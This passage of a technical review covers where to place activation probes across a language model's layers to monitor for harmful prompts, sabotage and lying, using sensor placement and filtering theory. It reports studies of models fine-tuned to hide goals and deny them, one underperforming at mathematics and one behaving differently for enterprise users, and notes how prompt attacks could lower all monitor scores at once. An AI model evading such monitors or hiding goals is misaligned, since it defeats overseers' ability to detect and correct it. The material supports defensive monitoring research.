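The formula for $d^2$ treats each site as one number, but a layer has thousands of entries. Joining 36 layers with 2,560 entries each gives a vector with 92,160 entries, and its covariance matrix has more than four billion distinct values. No safety dataset is large enough to estimate all of them. If a probe first compresses each layer to one score, the matrix has only 666 distinct values.

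A practical search then has four steps:

1. Train a probe at every layer and save its raw scores, before the squeeze into a probability, on examples it was not trained on.
2. Estimate $\Delta$ and $\Sigma$ from these scores.
3. Compute $d^2$ for every set of the desired size, or use greedy selection if there are too many sets.
4. For the best 20 or so sets, train a joint probe on the full activations and compare recall at a low false positive rate on new examples.

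The second step needs fresh examples because probes separate the classes better on their training data than on new data. Even with fresh examples, the estimate of $d^2$ is biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of layers. Suppose only one layer carries signal, with $d^2 = 4$, and the developer has 250 prompts of each class. The estimate then averages about 4.07 for a set of four layers and 4.63 for all 36, by a standard formula for Gaussian data. The 35 layers without signal would seem to raise the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.936. Comparing only sets of the same size reduces this problem, and the fourth step catches much of what remains.

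This procedure will usually miss a layer like D. A probe trained on D alone has no signal to learn from, so its direction is arbitrary and its score is unlikely to contain the noise that must be removed from A. To find such a layer, a developer can use greedy selection, training a probe on each candidate layer's full activations together with those of the layers already chosen. Choosing four layers out of 36 this way takes 138 joint probes, which is feasible for linear probes on saved activations.

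The Gaussian model can also fail because harmful prompts may vary more than harmless ones, or in different directions, which gives the two classes different covariances. Coutino and colleagues show that common distance measures are not submodular in this case either. They write the distance as the difference of two submodular functions and improve the set step by step, which leads to a local optimum.

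They tried several versions of this on a dataset of 303 patients, choosing among 14 medical attributes to predict heart disease. Plain greedy selection on the Kullback–Leibler divergence chose worse small sets than a standard method based on cross-validation. As the classifier received more attributes, its error fell and then rose, although in theory an extra sensor never increases the error. The researchers trained on only a fifth of the patients, so overfitting is a likely cause. Their comparison slightly favors their own methods, because they estimated the covariances from the whole dataset, including the test patients.

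### Unequal costs

If some sites take more resources to monitor than others, greedy selection can rank candidates by gain per unit of resource. This can go wrong when choosing a small site first leaves too little room for a larger, more useful one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a reading of the MLP neurons has 14,336 entries and a reading of the residual stream has 4,096. Suppose the storage limit is 16,384 entries per token, an MLP site has $d^2 = 5$, and several residual stream sites have $d^2 = 2$ but are near-copies of one another. A residual stream site has a higher $d^2$ per entry, so the algorithm takes it first and then has no room for the MLP site. The resulting monitor has an AUROC of about 0.84, while the MLP site alone would give about 0.94.

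The usual remedy is to run the search twice, once by gain and once by gain per unit of cost, and keep the better set. Krause and colleagues prove that a more elaborate algorithm can also achieve the factor of $1 - 1/e$ for their mutual information criterion when costs are unequal. For a monitor with a few dozen candidates, it is easier to list every set that fits the budget.

### Surviving the loss of a sensor

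A monitor may lose a reading if a software update breaks the code that collects it. To prepare for this, a developer can score each set by its performance after the worst single loss:

$$F_1(S) = \min_{s \in S} F(S \setminus \{s\})$$

This changes the ranking of the pairs in the four-layer example.

| Pair | AUROC with both layers | AUROC after the worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.921 | 0.910 |
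| A and C | 0.943 | 0.802 |
| A and D | 0.991 | 0.500 |

Layers A and B are the best pair by this measure, for the same reason they were a poor pair before. The pair with D is the most fragile. Even if D is the layer that fails, the monitor needs a new threshold, because a threshold set for 1% false positives flags about 8% of harmless prompts when D's reading freezes at its average.

The new criterion is not submodular either. A single layer scores zero, because losing it leaves nothing. Adding B to the empty set therefore gains nothing, while adding B to A gains 3.61 in $d^2$. Greedy selection has no basis for its first choice, since all candidates tie at zero. Krause and colleagues extended their temperature placements to allow for failed sensors and kept a guarantee. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) proposes an algorithm for the wider problem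 of choosing observations that do well under several criteria at once. A developer could apply it with one criterion for each possible loss of a layer, or one for each kind of attack the monitor must detect.

### Correcting wrong readings

A wrong reading is worse than a missing one because it isn't clear which sensor to ignore. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) study a linear system in which an attacker can make up to $q$ sensors report anything. The operator knows $q$ but not which sensors are affected. Fawzi et al. prove that the operator can recover the state exactly if and only if every nonzero state produces a nonzero reading in more than $2q$ sensors at some point. Equivalently, the system must stay observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed.

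The number is $2q$ rather than $q$ because the operator has to rule out every false explanation of the readings. Suppose $q = 1$ and some state $z$ affects only two sensors. If one sensor gives the reading that $z$ would produce and the other reads zero, either the state is $z$ and the second reading is false, or the state is zero and the first reading is false. A third sensor that responds to $z$ would show which explanation is correct.

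With $p$ sensors, the operator can correct for attacks on at most $(p-1)/2$ of them, rounded down. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) shows that this limit stays the same even if the attacker can switch between sensors over time.

The simplest way to apply this idea to a monitor is to take the median of an odd number of probe scores. Suppose three layers give an unsafe prompt scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.02, where a software fault caused the last score. The average is 0.59, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.7, but the median is 0.85, which is above it. This monitor needs three layers that can each detect the target fairly well alone, so C is a weak candidate and D is useless. The theorem also assumes that working sensors give exact readings, whereas probe scores are noisy, so the median protects against gross faults but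 does not guarantee exact recovery.

The theorem fits software faults better than attacks on language models, because it requires more than half of the sensors to remain uncorrupted, and one prompt can violate that condition however many layers the monitor reads. An attacker who writes prompts doesn't control each reading separately. A prompt that changes the activations at layer 10 also changes the input to every later layer, and an attacker who optimises the prompt against the whole monitor can try to lower all the scores together.

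## Comparing selected layers with evenly spaced layers and with all layers

A placement algorithm is only worth using if the layers it selects work better than those a developer could pick without it. The easy alternatives are to read every layer or a few evenly spaced ones. There is some evidence about reading every layer, but very little compares evenly spaced layers with anything else.

### Reading every layer

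Cunningham and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained linear probes on the joined activations of different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4, and set each threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot traffic. They then tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, excluding anyone whose attempts had been used to train the classifiers.

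An attack succeeded if a grading model judged the answer harmful and the probe never flagged it during generation. The probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on smaller sets of layers all let through more. This test is close to a deployed monitor's task because it measures missed attacks at a low false positive rate, on attempts by new people. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so its false alarm rate for scientists is probably well above 0.1%.

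The paper's text does not explain how Cunningham and colleagues chose the smaller sets of layers, and that choice affects what the result means. Neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information, so the full set would easily outperform eight of them. Eight layers spread over the whole model, or chosen by an algorithm, might perform much closer to the full set.

The result may also depend on having plenty of data. Cunningham and colleagues probably had enough examples to fit the weights for every layer, since adding more examples didn't improve their probe. Someone with 3,000 examples may not get the same result.

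Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, found instead that selected layers did slightly better than all layers. They studied encoders, which turn a text, image or recording into vectors for a classifier instead of generating text. On ModernBERT, an encoder with 22 layers, they compared a classifier that used four selected layers with one that learned a projection of every layer and joined the results. The four-layer classifier reached 94.19% accuracy at sorting requests to a digital assistant by domain, compared with 93.91% for the classifier on all 22. On a similar task with different categories, the scores were 78.51% and 77.51%. The classifier on all layers had 1.7 times as many parameters.

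These results don't really conflict. If most layers add little new information, including them can slightly lower accuracy, because fitting their weights introduces more error than the extra information removes. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' measure depends on the few attacks that look most like harmless traffic. A layer that helps detect one rare kind of attack could therefore matter a lot for a safety monitor and hardly change the accuracy of a topic classifier.

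### Adding a text classifier instead of more layers

A monitor can also gain from a sensor that isn't a layer. Cunningham and colleagues combined their all-layer probe with a small text classifier by averaging the two raw scores. This pair let through far fewer attacks than either monitor alone, while combining two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe and the small text classifier also ranked the attacks in less correlated ways than the two text classifiers did.

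The formula for $d^2$ predicts this, since a second sensor adds more when its errors differ from those of the first. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights of each pair on the test set, which biases the gains upward. The bias is probably small, because equal weights were nearly as good for the probe and the small classifier. A developer who already reads several layers may gain more from adding a text classifier than from reading more layers, although the classifier needs far more compute.

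### Joining, weighting and averaging layers

The best set of layers depends on how the monitor combines them. Three designs are common, here for a set of $n$ layers:

$$\text{joined:}\;\; \sum_l w_l \cdot h_l + b \qquad \text{weighted:}\;\; w \cdot \sum_l \alpha_l h_l + b \qquad \text{averaged:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_l \sigma(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l)$$

A joined probe fits the weights for all layers together, so it can use one layer's activations to cancel noise in another layer's score. A weighted sum of activations uses the same direction $w$ at every layer, which works well only if the target points in roughly the same direction throughout. Averaging separate probes allows a different direction at each layer, but because each probe is trained alone, none learns to cancel another's noise.

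The four-layer example from the discussion of placement algorithms shows how much this can matter. Layer A is the best single layer, B is almost a copy of it, and C is weaker but more independent. D carries no information about the target but shares much of A's noise. The table compares the best joint weights with a plain average of the raw scores.

| Layers read | AUROC, best joint weights | AUROC, plain average |
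|---|---|---|
| A | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| A and B | 0.921 | 0.919 |
| A and C | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| A and D | 0.991 | 0.772 |

Adding layer D makes a joined monitor much better but an averaged one much worse. A developer who plans to average should therefore choose layers that each detect the target well, rather than use an algorithm that rewards noise cancellation.

### Six evenly spaced layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues read the residual stream at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of each model's depth. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a knowing falsehood. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply added at the end.

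They compared four kinds of probe. The last column gives the number of trainable parameters for Kimi K3, one of the three largest models in the study.

| Probe | How it combines the six layers | Tokens read | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages one linear probe per layer | One | 43,014 |
| MLP ensemble | Averages one small neural network per layer | One | 11.0 million |
| Early-fusion covariance (EFC) | Joins the layers at each token, then uses their mean and covariance across tokens | Last question and answer | 5.5 million |
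| Axial | Small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | Last question and answer | 8.1 million |

One method for monitoring an agent adds a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "No." and then "Yes.", runs the model on both versions, and uses the difference between the probe's two scores. The question leads the model to bring the relevant information to a known token, which solves part of the placement problem without moving the probe to another layer.

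Changing the wording of the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

The main sabotage test used 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena collection, each with 25 honest runs and 25 runs with a hidden task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977. On BashArena, a similar test with 628 main tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These results suggest that six evenly spaced layers are enough for a strong monitor.

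The four probes scored within 0.05 of each other on all the larger models except Kimi K3. On that model, EFC and axial both scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.89 for the linear ensemble. The gap was wider on BashArena, where EFC and axial scored between 0.97 and 0.99 and the two ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.85, whichever question the researchers used.

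The joint probes, EFC and axial, may outperform the ensembles for reasons other than reading layers jointly instead of averaging them. They also read many tokens, while the ensembles read one, and they can represent more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap, since the MLP ensemble has more than either joint probe. Separating the effect of tokens from the effect of layers would take two more probes, one that reads many tokens at a single layer and one that reads six layers jointly at a single token.

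Some of the gap may come from tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and reused them for every model. On Kimi K3, the reused settings for the MLP ensemble ranked sixth out of 32, with an average validation AUROC of 0.917 per layer, compared with 0.946 for the best settings. Both ensembles also did best at the highest learning rate in the search, and the researchers expect a wider search would have lowered the ensembles' loss further.

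Kimi K3's chat format keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the text, while the usual setting for the other models removes it. They ruled out this difference as an explanation by keeping the reasoning for Nemotron-3, another model family, where EFC and axial still did not outperform the ensembles.

The ranking of the probes also changes at a 1% false positive rate. EFC caught more sabotage steps than the other probes on Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, but the linear ensemble caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra. This is surprising because, on the validation data for the same model, single-layer linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.969 and axial had 0.999. A developer who compared designs only on text like the training data would have expected axial to do clearly better.

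None of this tests where the six layers should be. The ensembles drop any layer with a training loss above 0.6 (guessing gives 0.69), but the highest loss in the final probes was 0.51, so no layer was ever dropped. The appendices vary the question and the amount and diversity of training data, but their contents list includes no experiment that moves the layers or changes their number. The study shows that evenly spaced layers can work well, but not that they work better than six selected layers or one good layer.

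Adding training data may be more worthwhile than choosing better layers. On the three largest models, the probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 transcripts.

### When the model may not hold the belief

Some failures in the same study are probably unrelated to placement. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probe had to distinguish false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, just above 0.8 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics.

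The researchers suspect that this model doesn't believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The probe read the same six layers in both cases, so the position of those layers can't explain the original failure.

Another model had the goal of steering questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, training kept it close to the original model. The probe's AUROC for enterprise customers was 0.997, and it caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. For free users, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe caught 2%, which is no better than chance at the same false positive rate.

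One explanation is that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one with no hidden goal to lie about. Six layers and one kind of probe can't prove that the belief is absent, and an AUROC of 0.75 suggests that some signal remains. But if the model holds the belief only in certain situations, reading more layers won't reveal it in the others. The developer would have to test the model in more situations, including ones that resemble the hidden goal's trigger.

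### Letting training choose the weights

A developer can also read every layer and use training to set how much each one counts. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built two-stage probes. The first stage combines all tokens at each layer into one vector. The second combines those vectors across layers and passes the result to a linear classifier.

The paper compares three ways of combining vectors. Fixed pooling takes the average or the maximum and needs about 3,000 parameters on Llama-3.2-3B. A scoring gate computes a weight for each vector and takes the weighted sum, which needs about 100,000. The third method uses attention, as in a transformer, and needs about 35 million. The table gives F1 scores in percent. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and WildGuardMix is a larger mixture of harmful and harmless ones.

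| Model | Training data | Test data | Pooling | Gate | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

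The probes rank in the same order in every row, and the advantage of learned weights is largest when the probe is tested on a new dataset. That's encouraging, because flexible probes often lose their advantage on unfamiliar text. But each probe uses the same method to combine tokens as it does to combine layers, so the gains might come entirely from weighting the tokens. The paper doesn't include a probe with a learned gate over tokens and a plain average over layers, which would separate the two effects.

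Meyoyan and Del Corro also looked at the layer weights that the gate learned on ToxicChat. The gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts, but put most of it on layers 27 and 28, and some on the embeddings, for harmless ones. They take this as a sign that the evidence is spread across layers and that a monitor on a single layer would miss some of it.

The gate's formula makes that conclusion less certain. With $v_l$ as the vector for layer $l$, the weights are

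$$\alpha_l = \frac{e^{s_l}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_l = \tanh(w \cdot v_l)$$

The function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1. With 29 vectors, one for the embeddings and one for each of 28 layers, the largest possible weight is therefore

$$\frac{e}{e + 28e^{-1}} \approx 0.21$$

The gate can't give any layer more than 21% of the weight, even if the other 28 are useless, so it would spread its weight across layers whether or not the evidence was spread out. In a 500-token prompt, no token can get more than 1.5%, which makes it hard to pick out one harmful phrase in a long text. Part of the attention probe's lead may come from having no such limit.

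The weights are also a poor guide for choosing a fixed set of layers. They change from prompt to prompt, and a small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one. Two neighbouring layers may both get high weights even though one would be enough.

### Formal selection against random layers

The closest thing to a test of formal selection is the main experiment of Batra and colleagues. Their algorithm, Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), builds a set one layer at a time. After choosing the first layer, it repeats three steps:

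1. From each remaining layer's activations, subtract the part that the chosen layers can predict linearly.
2. Use what is left to predict the part of the labels that the chosen layers haven't explained.
3. Give each layer a score and add the one with the lowest.

The score is

$$\text{Score}(l) = \text{Loss}_l + \alpha(1 - \text{Iso}_l) + \gamma\,\text{Red}_l - \eta\,\text{Tri}_l$$

$\text{Loss}_l$ is the prediction error from the second step. $\text{Iso}_l$ is high when the activations vary about equally in all directions, and $\text{Red}_l$ is high when the layer resembles one already chosen. $\text{Tri}_l$ is high when the class averages are far apart and not in a line. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1.0, $\gamma$ was 0.5 and $\eta$ was 0.1 or 0.

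Choosing layers by the loss term alone is nearly the same as greedy selection on $d^2$. For two equally common classes, the best linear fit explains $d^2/(4 + d^2)$ of the label variance, so the layer that lowers the error most also raises $d^2$ most. The loss term alone would favor a layer like D, but the redundancy term penalizes D because it strongly resembles A.

The table shows the accuracy on ModernBERT, in percent, for the two tasks of sorting requests to a digital assistant.

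| Layers | First task | Second task | Time to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 62.84 | 78.07 | none |
| Four random layers | 77.47 | 93.88 | none |
| Four best single layers, brief training | 76.76 | 91.06 | 168 seconds |
| Four best single layers, longer training | 78.81 | 94.55 | 840 seconds |
| Four layers chosen by LOES | 78.51 | 94.48 | 5 seconds |

On these tasks, using several layers helped far more than choosing them with LOES. Using four random layers instead of only the last one gained about 15 points on each task, and choosing the four with LOES gained another 1.0 and 0.6 points.

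Even that last point is uncertain. Three random layers scored 66.78 on the first task, less than the 69.26 for two random layers, so chance can evidently change a score by several points. The paper gives only one score for each size of random set, which is not enough to establish a one-point lead. The average and spread of scores over 100 random draws would be much more informative.

Choosing the four best single layers did slightly better than LOES when the probes were trained for longer. The paper calls this method greedy, but unlike the greedy algorithms in the sensor placement literature, it ignores overlap between layers. LOES was 160 times faster, but the 14 minutes it saved hardly matter for a monitor, since the developer will probably run a layer sweep anyway.

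Batra and colleagues also tried all 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base, which has 12 layers. The sets LOES chose scored 1.16 and 1.69 points below the best on two tasks. Part of this gap is probably chance, because the best of 220 measured scores tends to overstate how good that set is. Judging LOES also requires the score of a typical set, because LOES would have achieved little if most sets were within two points of the best.

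The gains over the last four layers were much larger. Across seven tasks, LOES averaged 64.89% on ModernBERT and 73.33% on BERT-large, compared with 56.27% and 70.11% for the last four layers. But the last four layers are adjacent, while LOES chose layers 1, 3, 4 and 15 for one of the ModernBERT tasks. Four evenly spaced layers would also have included early ones and might have gained just as much. The paper's main comparisons don't include an evenly spaced set, so they can't show whether the gains came from the criterion or the wider spread.

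LOES doesn't always select widely spaced layers either. It selected the last three layers of one image encoder and layers 4, 5 and 6 of another. The isotropy term is a likely cause, because it gives a layer the same bonus regardless of which layers the algorithm has already selected. If neighbouring layers all have high isotropy, the bonus can outweigh the penalty for redundancy.

### How formal selection can lose to even spacing

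Engineers have found that formal sensor placement can do worse than a simple rule. In *Flow Field Reconstruction with Sensor Placement Policy Learning*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated turbulent flow around a sphere. They placed sensors at 10% of the boundary points and used a neural network to estimate velocity and pressure at the others.

| Placement | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
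| Evenly spaced | 3.092 |
| Random | 4.110 |
| D-optimal (maximises a determinant) | 6.309 |
| QR pivoting | 6.988 |

The two formal methods had more than twice the error of even spacing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network, which reconstructs the flow more accurately from some layouts than from others. They trained it on evenly spaced and random sensors and don't mention retraining it for the formal methods' layouts, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar inputs. A developer who changes which layers an existing monitor reads would have the same problem, but retraining a linear probe is easy.

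They then trained a second network by reinforcement learning to place the sensors so as to minimise the reconstruction error. Over several shapes, this lowered the error by about 15% compared with even spacing. Even with this objective, beating even spacing was hard. Training took two million steps, and simpler versions of the procedure failed. For the sphere, leaving out one approximation gave an error of 3.178, slightly worse than even spacing, and skipping the first training stage gave 19.280.

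Otto and Rowley (2021), in *Inadequacy of Linear Methods for Minimal Sensor Placement and Feature Selection*, give a more general reason why QR pivoting and similar methods can fail. These methods choose sensors so that a linear formula can reconstruct the state from their readings, which favours readings with high variance. In a nonlinear system, a low-variance reading can determine a high-variance one even when the reverse is not true.

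Suppose an angle $\theta$ describes the state of a system. Sensor 1 reads $3\cos 2\theta$ and sensor 2 reads $\cos\theta$. Over a full cycle, their variances are 4.5 and 0.5, so a criterion based on variance picks sensor 1. But sensor 1 reads 3 at both 0° and 180°, while sensor 2 reads 1 at 0° and −1 at 180°. Since

$$3\cos 2\theta = 6\cos^2\theta - 3$$

anyone with sensor 2 can calculate the reading of sensor 1. A linear method misses this because the two readings are uncorrelated.

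Otto and Rowley found the same problem in a simulated flow where a shock wave meets a layer of mixing gas. The two strongest patterns in the flow repeat twice in every cycle. Three sensors chosen by QR pivoting followed those patterns, so they gave the same readings at different points in the cycle. Their own method found two sensors whose readings distinguished every point in the cycle. A nonlinear reconstruction from those two sensors explained 98.6% of the variance in new snapshots, while any linear reconstruction from two readings would have explained less than half.

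Their method scores a set of sensors by looking at pairs of states:

$$f_\gamma(S) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \min\!\left(\frac{\|m_S(x) - m_S(x')\|^2}{\gamma^2},\; 1\right) \|g(x) - g(x')\|^2$$

Here $m_S(x)$ contains the readings in state $x$, $g(x)$ is the target, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference between readings that counts as fully detectable. The score is low if two states have different targets but nearly the same readings. This criterion is submodular, so the guarantee for greedy selection applies.

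The criterion could also be used for detection. If $g$ is 1 for unsafe prompts and 0 for harmless ones, only pairs with one prompt of each kind contribute. In the earlier example where a prompt is unsafe if exactly one of two entries is 1, the class averages are identical, so $d^2$ is zero even for both readings together. With $\gamma = 1$, the criterion detects this pattern, because one reading separates two of the four possible pairs and both readings together separate all four.

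In language models, however, any two prompts give different activations, so irrelevant variation can separate the pairs as well as the target does. Even a reading of pure noise scores well if its variance is large enough. Developers would need to rescale the readings and check the chosen layers on new examples.

For a linear monitor, $d^2$ remains the more natural criterion. The lesson from the flow experiments applies more to nonlinear probes such as axial, because layers chosen for a linear probe may leave out information that a nonlinear probe could use.

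### An experiment to compare the rules

Neither Hollinsworth and colleagues nor Meyoyan and Del Corro used a Gramian or $d^2$ to choose layers, and Cunningham and colleagues mention neither in their text. A direct comparison would not be difficult.

A model with 36 layers has 7,140 possible sets of three. If training a joint linear probe on saved activations takes one second, a researcher can train one for every set in two hours. The results would show how much the choice of layers matters, and where each of these rules lands among all possible choices:

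- three evenly spaced layers;
- the three best single layers;
- greedy selection on $d^2$, using one probe score per layer;
- greedy selection with joint probes on the full activations;
- QR pivoting on the activations, without labels;
- greedy selection on the log determinant of a Gramian.

To compute the Gramian, the researcher could change the embeddings slightly in 100 random directions and record how each layer's activations change. If $M_l$ holds the changes at layer $l$, with one column per direction, then $M_l^\top M_l$ is that layer's Gramian, and the Gramian of a set of layers is the sum of their Gramians. The activations need rescaling first, or later layers would score higher just because their vectors are longer. This criterion measures how well the layers reveal the input in general, so it would probably do worse than the criteria that use labels.

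Every rule should choose its layers on validation data. The comparison should then use recall at a 1% false positive rate on new examples, including some from a different source. With 10,000 harmless test prompts, about 100 would score above the threshold, enough to keep the threshold fairly stable. If two monitors disagree on 10% of 1,000 unsafe prompts, the standard error of the difference between their recalls would be about one percentage point, so the test could detect a difference of two or three points but not a smaller one.

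The researcher should also train a probe on all 36 layers, with its own penalty strength, and repeat everything with a tenth of the training data. If overfitting explains why four layers matched all 22 in ModernBERT, small sets of layers should do better relative to all 36 when there is less data.

The spread of the 7,140 results would help show how much the choice of layers matters, even before the rules are ranked. If a typical set scored within a point of the best, there would be little reason to use any selection algorithm. If scores varied widely and even spacing usually came close to the best, a developer could use even spacing and skip the search. Formal selection would be worth the effort only if it beat even spacing by a clear margin on several targets and models, because a win on one could easily come from the layers where that target happens to be readable.

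## Following an unsafe state from token to token

Once its layers are chosen, a monitor still has to combine scores from many tokens, because any one score is noisy and an unsafe state may last for only part of a text. A standard tool for this in control engineering is a state observer, which keeps a running estimate of a hidden state and corrects it with each new noisy measurement. Here, $k$ counts tokens instead of layers.

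### The Luenberger observer

The simplest design takes its name from the engineer David Luenberger:

$$\hat{x}(k+1) = A\,\hat{x}(k) + L\,\big(y(k) - C\,\hat{x}(k)\big)$$

The first term moves the estimate $\hat{x}$ forward by the system's own rule. The bracket, called the innovation, is the difference between the actual reading and the one the estimate predicts. The gain $L$ sets how strongly the observer reacts to that difference. If the readings have no noise, subtracting this equation from $x(k+1) = A\,x(k)$ gives the estimation error:

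$$e(k+1) = (A - LC)\,e(k)$$

The error decays to zero if every eigenvalue of $A - LC$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. In an observable system, an engineer can choose $L$ to make the error decay as fast as they like, but a fast observer can magnify noise. In the earlier system, a sensor reads $x_1$, and a second variable $x_2$ leaks into $x_1$ with strength $c$. Setting both eigenvalues to 0.5 requires $L = (1, 0.5)$ when $c$ is 0.5, and $L = (1, 25)$ when $c$ is 0.01. With the larger gain, a reading error of 0.05 shifts the estimate of $x_2$ by 1.25, which is more than the difference between safe and unsafe.

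### Choosing the gain from the noise

The Kalman filter has the same structure but calculates the gain from the noise levels. Kiruluta (2026), in *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry*, describes it as optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise. For a monitor, the simplest case is a single hidden score that drifts slowly. At each token the score changes by a random amount with variance $q$, and the probe measures it with an error of variance $r$. Let $P$ be the variance of the filter's own error after the previous token. The filter then takes four steps:

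$$P^- = P + q, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + r}, \qquad \hat{s} \leftarrow \hat{s} + K(y - \hat{s}), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P^-$$

Drift makes the estimate less certain, so $P^-$ is larger than $P$. A new reading makes it more certain again. The gain $K$ is close to 1 when the estimate is much less reliable than the reading, and close to 0 in the opposite case. After enough tokens, the two effects balance and $K$ settles at a constant. Balance requires $q = K P^-$, and the formula for the gain gives $P^- = rK/(1-K)$, so

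$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{K^2}{1-K}$$

Some deployed probes use an exponential average, which mixes each new score with the previous average:

$$m(t) = \alpha\,y(t) + (1-\alpha)\,m(t-1) = m(t-1) + \alpha\,\big(y(t) - m(t-1)\big)$$

The second form is a Luenberger observer with one state variable, $A = C = 1$ and $L = \alpha$. It is also the Kalman filter for a drifting score once the gain has become constant, so choosing $\alpha$ means assuming a ratio of drift to noise.

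| Gain | Drift variance ÷ measurement variance | Plain average with the same noise reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 tokens |
| 0.18 | 0.04 | 10 tokens |
| 0.12 | 0.016 | 16 tokens |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 19 tokens |

The last column assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. Kramár and colleagues test an exponential average with a gain of 0.5, following earlier work. That gain is optimal for a score that changes quickly, with a drift variance half the measurement variance. A gain of 0.1 suits a score whose typical drift per token is about a tenth of the measurement error.

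A developer can estimate $q$ and $r$ from saved scores. Under this model, the difference between neighbouring scores has variance $q + 2r$, and the difference between scores two tokens apart has variance $2q + 2r$. If these variances are 1.0 and 1.2, then $q$ is 0.2, $r$ is 0.4 and the best gain is 0.5. Attention shares information between tokens, so real errors are probably correlated and this estimate is only a starting point. This gain also minimises the squared error in tracking the score, which may not give the best recall at a low false positive rate.

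### Eight scores, two gains

Suppose a probe's raw scores have a mean of 0 on harmless text and 3 on unsafe text, with a standard deviation of 1. Token 2 gets a high score by chance, and an unsafe passage begins at token 5. Both averages start at 0.

| Token | Score | Gain 0.5 | Gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
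| 5 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.38 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.69 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.84 | 1.24 |

The two averages need different thresholds. On harmless text with independent errors, their standard deviations settle at 0.58 for a gain of 0.5 and 0.23 for a gain of 0.1, so thresholds of three standard deviations are about 1.73 and 0.69. With a gain of 0.5, the stray score triggers a false alarm at token 2. With a gain of 0.1, it doesn't, and the monitor raises the alarm at token 6, one token after the passage begins. If the scores return to 0 after token 8, the average with a gain of 0.1 stays above its threshold for five more tokens, while the other drops below its threshold immediately.

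### When averaging hides the unsafe passage

The drift model suits a state that builds up and persists, rather than a single harmful request inside a long document. Averaging over the whole text can hide such a request. If each harmless token scores −1 and each token of a 20-token harmful request scores 8, the average is 2.6 in a 50-token prompt and −0.9998 in a million-token prompt.

An exponential average gives old tokens little weight, so it depends on the length of the request but hardly on the length of the text before it. Starting from 0, three high scores in a row bring the average to 88% of their level with a gain of 0.5, but only to 27% with a gain of 0.1. Because the average can fall again after the request, Kramár and colleagues use its maximum over the prompt as the final score.

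Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a million-token prompt 63% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues measured both problems on requests about cyberattacks to Gemini. To make long prompts, they placed a short request before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. They compared several rules:

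- An attention probe takes a weighted average over the prompt, with weights it computes from the activations.
- A MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads. It takes each head's highest score over all tokens and adds these up.
- A rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest one.

| Rule for combining tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
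|---|---|---|
| Plain average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
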